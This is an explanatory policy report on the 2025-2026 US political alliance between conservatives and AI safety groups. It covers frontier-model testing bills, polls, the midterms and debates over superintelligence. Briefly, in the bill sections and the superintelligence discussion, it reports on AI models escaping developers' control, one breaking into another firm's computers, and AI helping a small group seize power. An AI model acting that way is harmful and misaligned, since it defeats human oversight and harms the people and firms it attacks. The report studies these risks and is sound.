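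Critics on the left and the right doubted that the arrangement was really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called it "'voluntary' in name only." Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute had already written in June of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism,'" according to Lennett. Sam Altman, by contrast, posted that the order "gets the balance right." Lawfare observed that the companies welcomed the order before the framework's terms existed, so a company that cooperated early could hope to influence the terms.

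The accelerationists therefore got something close to licensing, and Humans First got government review without an enforceable public rule. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), but the administration had not done so by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

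The framework should also bother China hawks because it does not restrict open models once a developer has released them, and it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### From a cross-party group to a conservative one

Conservatives and AI safety advocates had found common cause a year earlier in opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she learned of the moratorium just after her legislature had passed a law to protect children from AI. The Texas legislature normally meets every other year, so she would have had to wait two years to respond. Her opposition did not depend on a theory of superintelligence, though people who held such a theory also wanted to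 defeat the moratorium.

Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, said the center had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay once it had raised donations.

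At first the group was deliberately bipartisan. Ornstein had been a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, recruited on the left, and Kremer recruited on the right. Joe Allen was a senior fellow.

In March 2026 about 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. The organizers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 technology companies, including Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their biggest investors. Spitfire News reported that the audience appeared to lean liberal, that all three speakers from the group had backgrounds in left-wing organizing, and that Allen sat in a back corner without speaking.

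A month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the earlier version had sounded good in theory but "just wasn't going to work" because the left and right use different language and work in different ways. Her explanation is plausible, since the two sides have had more success with joint letters, which people can sign without joining the same organization or adopting the same language.

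### The "astroturf" charge

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, accused Humans First of being astroturf, a campaign that wealthy interests organize to look like a spontaneous popular movement. He argued that effective altruists had trouble appealing to conservatives because their donors were "all Bay Area progressives," so they set up a conservative-looking group to promote the same regulations. During the March meeting, Sacks shared Schachtel's essay and called the group "a censorship power play." The post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News, and Musk called the essay "troubling."

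The charge is partly true. The Center for AI Safety created the group and lent it money, as Ornstein said openly. The center's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a supporter of effective altruism.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. She added that she was raising money herself and that many of the group's critics had taken money from AI companies. Her reply is reasonable about Moskovitz but less complete about the center, because she was already working for Humans First in March, when Ornstein said the group had yet to repay the loan.

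Other versions of the charge are weaker. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total covers left-of-center politics, grantmaking and lobbying, and doesn't show how much reached Humans First. The Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA Anti-AI Group's Conservative Branding Crumbles* treats Humans First's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its "America First" position. This seems to get the order backward, since the group called itself nonpartisan in March and became conservative in April.

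Schachtel's charge also does not explain why these conservatives hold their views. Allen published *Dark Aeon* in 2023, and Bannon had been warning his listeners about AI for more than a year before the letter. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The center seems to have funded and organized people who already agreed with it about AI.

Polls suggest that many Republican voters agree too. In a Future of Life Institute survey released the day after Trump dropped the order, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and questions about safety tests tend to get favorable answers. The survey is good evidence that Republicans don't object to the idea, but it reveals little about how much they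 care about it.

A group's funding doesn't affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or whether a government test would detect that ability. Funding is a reason to check an advocate's claims more carefully, and the same scrutiny applies equally to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, who had business interests in the order they opposed.

AI safety money has since reached conservatives more openly. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million in February. The allies therefore disagree about Anthropic, which funds part of the campaign but is also among the companies whose money Humans First asked politicians to refuse.

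In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls fit the aims of AI safety groups, because slowing China would make it less risky for the United States to slow down. The visa restrictions are harder to explain if Humans First is a front for effective altruists. AI safety groups have no obvious reason to want them, and the Institute for Progress proposed the opposite. A simpler explanation is that Kremer's group is conservative and wants less immigration, though a front group might add such a policy to appear conservative.

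### Statements across party lines

The Future of Life Institute organized the broadest of the joint appeals in October 2025. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. They did not need to agree on why superintelligence would be bad. They also did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached agreement, or how a government would enforce the ban in other countries.

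Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site that relayed an NBC News report. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organizations endorsed it, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Most of the others work on AI safety, technology policy or progressive causes, so the list of organizations looks less balanced than the list of individual signers.

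The demands became more specific once Congress was working on a bill. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter that ARI (2026) published. They had three main requests:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine models and how companies develop them, and companies should have to accept these audits.
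- Federal law should be a minimum, so that states could add stricter rules.

The second request goes beyond the Humans First letter, which was about approving models before release. The September signers complained that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. A rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers during testing.

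The third request should appeal to conservatives who defended state laws against the moratorium, but the Institute for Family Studies was the only organization on the list with a clear conservative identity, though Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also signed. Humans First did not sign. Toscano's institute appears on the declaration and the September letter, and Toscano himself signed the May letter, so the institute is a better example of a lasting partnership than Humans First.

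Bannon and Bernie Sanders made their appeal the day before the September letter. They agreed that unrestrained AI is dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. The pairing gets attention because the two men disagree about nearly everything else, but it brings few votes in Congress, where most Republicans are closer to the Chamber of Commerce than to Bannon.

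### Bills to test frontier models

The proposals differ most in whether companies would have to take part and whether the government could stop a release.

| Proposal | Must companies take part? | When could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Yes | If the developer does not cooperate with testing |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Yes | Whenever it withholds approval |
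| Trump's order, June 2026 | No | Never, under the order itself |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Yes | If it finds the model unsafe |
| SAFE AI Act draft, November 2026 | Yes | If it finds the model dangerous |

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act four weeks after Hawley's NatCon speech. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with secret technical work. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to give the department information about these models, including the underlying code on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

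The department would look for signs that a model could escape human control or help an adversary. It would recommend permanent rules to Congress and could propose that the government take over some AI systems. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This bill would require a company to submit its model for testing, but the model would not have to pass. The bill is weaker than the Humans First letter, though much stronger than Trump's order. Its fixed computation threshold can also miss some of the most capable models, because developers keep learning to build better models with less computation.

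Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. It would have put requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and overridden state AI laws for three years. Steinhauser praised the bill for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

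One text of a later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, names Obernolte as its sponsor. The bill provides for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. By December Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revision removed the allies' main objection to the June draft but left out what they had asked the Senate for in September.

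Senators were discussing a different deal that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block unsafe models, but the draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had produced no law by early December.

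The Senate draft presented the alliance with a tradeoff that would affect its members differently. An AI safety researcher who fears extinction might give up every state chatbot law for a federal power to stop a dangerous model, but a parent in Utah or Texas who joined because of chatbots would lose by that trade. The September signers avoided the choice by asking for both strong federal standards and continued state authority.

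The SAFE AI Act appears to be the proposal that Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah announced on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer described the act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast their capabilities grow. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

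Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers, the company would have to pay for the damage even if nobody had told the agents to do it. Companies would then have to take into account costs that otherwise fall on the victims, and officials would not have to predict every danger. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay for anyone who thinks the danger is close.

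Maloy supported the SAFE AI Act even though the White House had opposed a frontier AI bill from a Republican legislator in her state earlier in the year. She was the only Republican behind the Act, although dozens of Trump's supporters had asked him for much the same power to block models six months earlier.

### Trump's attack on Amodei and what the alliance has won

Trump rejected new rules during the Senate talks. In early September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. On September 14 Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump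 Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). Moments earlier Vance had told reporters that Congress and the administration should agree on how to regulate AI.

Trump argued in his post that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In June, his administration restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without any new law, which supports his claim. But officials used that power case by case, and companies had no published standard to meet. The next president will also inherit that power. Sacks had warned Trump in May that a later administration might abuse a voluntary testing system, and the same warning applies to power that depends on one president's judgment.

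The alliance has most clearly succeeded in blocking legislative proposals. Conservatives and AI safety groups both helped defeat the moratorium and the later attempt to put preemption in the defense bill. They have also helped make government testing of frontier models a position Republicans can hold in public, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would let the government block a model.

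The alliance has won much less from Trump. The government now reviews some models before release, but the alliance cannot take much credit for that. Officials were already negotiating the order when Humans First sent its letter, and Mythos had given them their own reason to act. The signers wanted approval to be mandatory, but Trump's order explicitly does not require it. The framework is still secret, and Congress has not required any company to test a model.

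Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted in May that the letter alone would change anything. He told WCBM that it mattered more that a coalition with money could work within states, talk to church groups and fund candidates. The coalition had a chance to do so in the midterm elections that November.

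## Data centers, conservative voters and the 2026 midterms

Most signers of the Humans First letter led an organization or a church, so the letter is weak evidence of what ordinary conservatives think of AI. Polls and the November 2026 election results are better evidence.

### The Institute for Family Studies polls

The Institute for Family Studies has polled Americans on AI several times, usually with the pollster YouGov. Institute for Family Studies (2026) lists the institute's early surveys on preemption, and Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reprints the first results.

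| Date | Sample | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | The ten-year moratorium on state laws | 55% against, 18% in favor |
| September 2025 | 2,000 | Preemption | Opposition in both parties |
| November 2025 | 1,000 | Preemption through the annual defense bill | About 3 to 1 against |
| Published January 2026 | Almost 6,200 | Regulation, liability and voting | Most want AI companies regulated and penalized for harm |
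| May 2026 | 1,000 | White House vetting of AI systems for safety | 82% in favor, 4% against |

Only the January survey looked closely at Trump voters in particular states. The Institute for Family Studies sampled five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah), along with Michigan and the country as a whole. It chose states that had important elections coming or had already regulated AI. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in the Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm. When shown strongly worded statements about AI, respondents agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with Marc Andreessen.

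The Institute for Family Studies campaigns against preemption, so the wording of its questions matters. In November 2025, its *Poll* asked about "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill." Some people who would accept a national AI standard may dislike attaching one to a defense bill. The comparison of statements also depends on which ones the pollsters picked. A passage from Andreessen about curing disease would probably do better than one calling delay a form of murder. In the June poll, more than a quarter of voters neither supported nor opposed the moratorium, which suggests that many had not thought about it.

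These polls, like the Future of Life Institute's survey, are better evidence of what conservatives would accept than of how they will vote. A respondent can say she would oppose a candidate over AI without having to weigh AI against immigration or abortion.

### Why polls disagree about the parties

Pollsters without a stake in the dispute also find broad support for rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The question is fairer than most because it includes a drawback of the rules.

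Republicans and Democrats report similar levels of general concern about AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021, the figures were 45 percent and 31 percent. The gap closed because concern rose much more among Democrats than among Republicans.

Partisan differences appear when a question involves the government. Pew found in 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 36 percent of Democrats, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Some Republicans may have been expressing confidence in Trump, who was then president, rather than in AI. *Poll* (2026), a news report from May, similarly found Trump voters more optimistic than Kamala Harris's voters about both AI and the administration's plans for it. Trump voters still doubted that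 the industry should develop AI without government safeguards. Dean Ball said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome."

Chance also explains some of the disagreement between polls. A typical poll of 1,000 people might include 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is about 7 percentage points, so one poll can show Republicans 5 points more favorable to AI while the next shows no gap, even if nobody has changed their mind.

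### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the Ohio communities of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. That cap allows small facilities but excludes the clusters companies use to train frontier models. The Institute for Progress had wanted special zones for clusters that use 200 times as much power as the cap allows.

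Many of the people who voted for these bans must have been Trump supporters, because Piqua, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Defiance are in counties where Trump won roughly two-thirds of the vote or more in 2024. Trump had strongly backed data centers, writing that they produced "LIQUID GOLD," as The American Conservative noted that summer. The LessWrong commenter on NatCon had expected much of the movement to follow Trump on AI, but these voters did not follow him on data centers.

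The measures are a less reliable guide to national opinion because they tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or residents have already organized. They also differed in force, with advisory questions and zoning referendums listed alongside bans in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). But opposition to data centers does not seem limited to a few towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new ones.

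Opposing a data center is different from worrying about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed electricity costs, local control and land use among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasized utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting over for years. Most of these complaints would apply equally to a data center that stored bank records instead of running AI. A ban in Piqua also does little for someone who fears superintelligence if the company can build in the next county.

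Many Republican politicians want data center operators to pay extra for power or generate their own. That could satisfy homeowners who are angry about their electricity bills, but it would not help people who expect AI to take their jobs, or residents who object to a data center's noise and the loss of land.

Some of the votes were probably also protests against AI. Data centers are among the few parts of the industry that a town can vote on, and Humans First had planned rallies against them in five states, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). The ballot results cannot show how many voters used a zoning question to express a broader fear.

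### What the exit polls measured

The exit polls have the same problem. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reported that 56 percent of voters in an NBC poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a substation and a voter afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also put the share at over half but added that data centers were not the most crucial issue. The television networks usually share an exit poll, so both reports probably describe the same result.

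CBS News found that large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, nationally and in every closely contested Senate state. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This counts against the Institute for Family Studies' suggestion that a Republican who sides with the AI companies will lose Trump voters in large numbers.

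A small number of Republicans switching their votes could still decide a close race. Suppose Republicans make up 45 percent of the voters in an evenly divided state and 3 percent of them switch to the Democrat. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2.7 points (0.45 × 0.03 × 2). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won his Senate race after making data centers central to his campaign and calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers." Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats win that year. It may well have, but people who disliked data centers were already more likely to be Democrats, and the exit polls do not separate those Democrats from voters who switched.

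### The super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. The total includes money from both sides of the debate over regulation.

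The largest group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, funded mainly by Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It wants one federal law to preempt state laws. The rival Public First network wants binding rules for frontier developers. By November Anthropic had given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, twice as much as in February. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit is tied to separate Republican, Democratic and bipartisan PACs. A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, draws on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and tries to make AI money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it.

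In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. By November 6, however, those groups and the populists had together reported spending $44.4 million on races, compared with $27.9 million for the industry's side. Much of the money on both sides went to primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future* (2026), the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York Democrat who had written a state AI law, lost his primary for Congress. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Leading the Future had supported only Republicans by mid-March and accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending in the state's congressional races.

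Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the change to a backlash from both parties. By late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Gage gives the following results.

| Group | Candidates | Result in November |
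|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Republicans in three competitive races | All three lost |
| Public First network | Four Democrats | All four won |
| Public First network | Five Republicans | Four lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| AI populists | Ten candidates they opposed, nine of them Republicans | All ten lost |

Gage credits the populists with 11 successes, but two of their groups both opposed Husted, so only ten people lost.

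Leading the Future's biggest loss was in the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the overall results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Public First's own Republicans also lost, and by the same reasoning their defeat would be a blow to AI safety.

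Party explains most of these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that spent against Republicans in close races was likely to look successful whatever its message. Florida's 25th district is a useful case because the usual pairing was reversed. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First, Scott Singer. Of the populists' ten targets, only Jimmy Gomez of California was a Democrat, so his is the only defeat that a swing to the Democrats cannot explain.

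The cryptocurrency industry is another comparison because its super PACs were not campaigning about AI. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main crypto network, Fairshake, lost three of its four competitive general-election races. The three losing candidates it backed, including Husted, were all Republicans. It won the fourth, Ricketts's race, after spending almost $13.5 million on it, so Public First deserves little of the credit for the only Republican win in the table.

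White also shows why a group's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Over the whole cycle, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Counting only competitive races is fairer, but that leaves just three for Leading the Future. If each of its candidates had a one-in-three chance of winning, all three would lose about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), and more often if one national swing affected every race.

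The results therefore don't show that AI money hurts Republican candidates, but they make it harder for the industry to frighten members of Congress with the prospect of its spending. They are equally discouraging for AI safety groups that hoped to build a Republican wing. Public First Action's separate conservative project, however, began with politicians who were already well known, running advertisements that featured Hawley and Senator Tom Cotton.

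### What the Alliance for a Better Future wants

The American Conservative calls the Alliance for a Better Future a socially conservative group, while Gage calls it "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. Its origins and program support the first description.

Brad Littlejohn chairs the alliance's policy council. His *Fighting for a Better Future* traces the group to a chat among conservatives who were fighting the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. They met that September and adopted the principle "no preemption without protection," meaning that Congress should not override state laws until it has passed strong protections of its own. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state laws without first passing what these conservatives would call protection. The alliance also calls for making AI companies answerable to the families they affect, for technology that adds to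 workers' skills, and for federalism and subsidiarity.

The alliance launched on March 23, 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) described it as a coalition of conservatives and advocates of stronger laws on AI and children's online safety. Its policy council has representatives from nine organizations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

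The "pro-AI" label probably comes from Alliance for Better Future's own publicity, such as *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The group's chairman, Tim Estes, is an AI entrepreneur who wants the United States to win the AI race and says that doing so requires AI that people can trust. Most conservatives support AI in this sense, which is compatible with wanting much stricter rules.

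Gage is right that the group backs Republicans. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost Senate races. The total, about $2 million, is a fifth of the minimum that the Alliance for a Better Future had said it would spend on advocacy that year. The spending on Rogers and Hinson is weak evidence about AI policy, since any conservative group might want a Republican Senate. The spending on Collins fits the alliance's stated purpose better than it fits Gage's label, because she had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

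## Where conservative, AI safety and accelerationist arguments part

Conservatives and AI safety groups have supported many of the same bills, and both spent money on Republican candidates in November 2026. They don't need to agree on what a good future would look like to cooperate against a technology that might kill people. Their reasons are easier to compare in a case where the technology works.

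### A superintelligence that works

Suppose an American company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, cures disease, does nearly all work and keeps everyone in the world comfortable. Few writers have discussed exactly this case, so some of the positions below are inferences from what they have said about similar cases.

Accelerationists would have the least to complain about, since Andreessen promises cures and abundance in his manifesto. But he also wrote there that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by ..." and that people are meant to be useful and proud. He was attacking government payments, but his argument suggests he would also dislike the same dependence on a company, especially one without competitors. Verdon would probably complain that a few people were using a superintelligence for human comfort instead of letting intelligence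 spread.

Ruxandra Teslo has argued for faster clinical trials, a favorite cause of the progress movement. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she objects to a future in which people are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction they no longer choose. She is describing a world that an AI runs, while in this example the company's leaders give the orders. Most people would have equally little say in both cases. She also finds hardly any good account of how people would stay useful to one another.

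AI safety researchers would first ask how anyone knows that the system obeys. Some also object to a system that does obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI loyal to a small group could help that group seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, and an obedient superintelligence would remove that check. Other researchers fear that citizens will lose influence more slowly as AI replaces their labor, since governments listen to them partly out of need for their work and taxes. Yudkowsky raised a more personal objection in 2008 to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live pleasantly among much more capable machines. He thought it sad that the humans no longer mattered much to their own story.

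Miller's NatCon talk was mostly about what superintelligence would do to work, marriage and religion if humanity survived, and Hawley thinks work makes ordinary people independent. This report infers two further conservative responses. A religious conservative might cite Alexis de Tocqueville's 1840 warning about a mild government that would look after its citizens' pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood. A national conservative might ask what the company owes to Americans in particular.

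Dependence therefore bothers people in all four groups. They differ over how much they would give up to avoid it.

### Dignity and the sum of welfare

If welfare means comfort and pleasure, the total in this example is very high, and someone who cares only about the total has little reason to object. That person might even want to go further. Suppose the resources that support one person could instead run *n* digital minds, each with a fraction *w* of a person's welfare. Replacing the person raises the total whenever

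n × w > 1

A thousand minds that each have a hundredth of a person's welfare would together have ten times one person's welfare. Few people accept this conclusion. Michael Druggan comes close in an exchange with other social media users that appears in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*. When someone wrote that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh." He added that ideally humans would coexist with superintelligence, but he thought superintelligence was valuable enough to justify the risk.

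*The technology of liberalism* contrasts adding up welfare with drawing boundaries around each person that nobody may cross. It observes that the abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights fit either view, which helps explain why people could work for such causes without choosing one. Superintelligence may force the choice, because it could raise total welfare while taking away people's control over their lives.

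Many AI safety researchers accept such boundaries, so they do not judge outcomes by total welfare alone. Conservatives usually mean something stricter by dignity. A boundary protects a person's choices, and the person can normally waive it, but a religious conservative thinks some choices are wrong even when everyone involved consents. If every adult voted for the world in the example, the religious conservative's grounds for objecting would not change, while a liberal would have fewer. A liberal can still reject any transfer of control that people could not later reverse. The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill used the same reasoning when he denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, since they would be using their freedom to give it up forever.

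### Whose values an aligned system should hold

Leo XIV's point that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values applies to the example, because the system obeys only its makers. AI safety thinkers have tried to solve this problem. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He proposed this partly to stop programmers from imposing their own values. The forum post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes hypothetical AIs that try to follow "consensus human values." These AIs would ask people for their opinions on proposals and consult trusted humans on subjects the AIs had not yet mastered, such as philosophy.

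Conservatives have two good reasons to doubt these plans. First, an AI that looked for a moral consensus would find none about embryos, for example, so it would have to overrule somebody or settle on a compromise that some believers regard as killing. Second, Yudkowsky's proposal depends on predicting what people would believe if they knew more. Atheists and Catholics disagree about whether more knowledge would weaken or strengthen religious faith, and whoever designs the prediction could build in one side's answer without meaning to.

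AI safety researchers can reply that every powerful system will follow somebody's instructions or values, and that a flawed attempt to include everyone is better than obedience to one company. Accelerationists would rather have many systems and let people choose among them. According to Gage, Andreessen's firm uses "democratize AI" to mean open-source models and deregulation, while AI populists use it to mean public ownership and access. Open models could give a Catholic school a tutor that teaches Catholic doctrine, but they would not help much once one company had a superintelligence far ahead of every other system.

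### Whether AI can be a person

If the superintelligence in the example can suffer, everyone's comfort depends on the obedience of a being that can be harmed. Some AI safety researchers take this possibility seriously. Anthropic hired a researcher in 2024 to study the welfare of AI models, and in 2025 it let some of its models end abusive conversations. Religious conservatives who believe human worth comes from being made in God's image deny that a machine could have the same worth, but they could still think it wrong to be cruel to a machine that felt pain, as many of them think it wrong to be cruel to animals.

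Several Republican states have dealt with the legal question in advance.

| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Excludes AI, animals and parts of the environment from the legal meaning of "person" |
| Utah | 2024 law | Stops state bodies from recognizing AI, animals, plants, land or water as legal persons |
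| Ohio | 2025 bill | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from marrying, owning property or running a company |

The three laws are weak evidence of concern about AI. Legislators were also responding to campaigns for the rights of nature, such as one in Utah for the Great Salt Lake, and added AI to a longer list. The Ohio bill is more clearly about AI.

Legal personhood does not require a mind. Corporations can own property and sign contracts because this is useful, so the best argument for these measures is practical. If an AI system could be legally responsible for its own actions, a company might blame the system for the harm it caused, and the system might have no money to pay the victims. A similar bill in Missouri provided that calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce its owner's or developer's liability. AI safety advocates who want developers to pay for harm should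 like that provision.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who take the interests of digital minds seriously, also point out that a mind able to copy itself a million times could win elections if each copy had a vote. That is a reason for caution even if some AI systems deserve moral concern. But declaring a system nonsentient by law does not make it so, and a law against AI personhood does not stop a human director from signing whatever an AI recommends.

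### The transhumanist background of AI safety

Several founders of AI safety were transhumanists first. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in an email list for Extropians, who hoped to overcome aging and death through technology. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. He turned to preventing a catastrophe after deciding that a carelessly built superintelligence would probably cause one. Thiel gave the institute more than $1 million, and years later named Yudkowsky as an example of an Antichrist figure.

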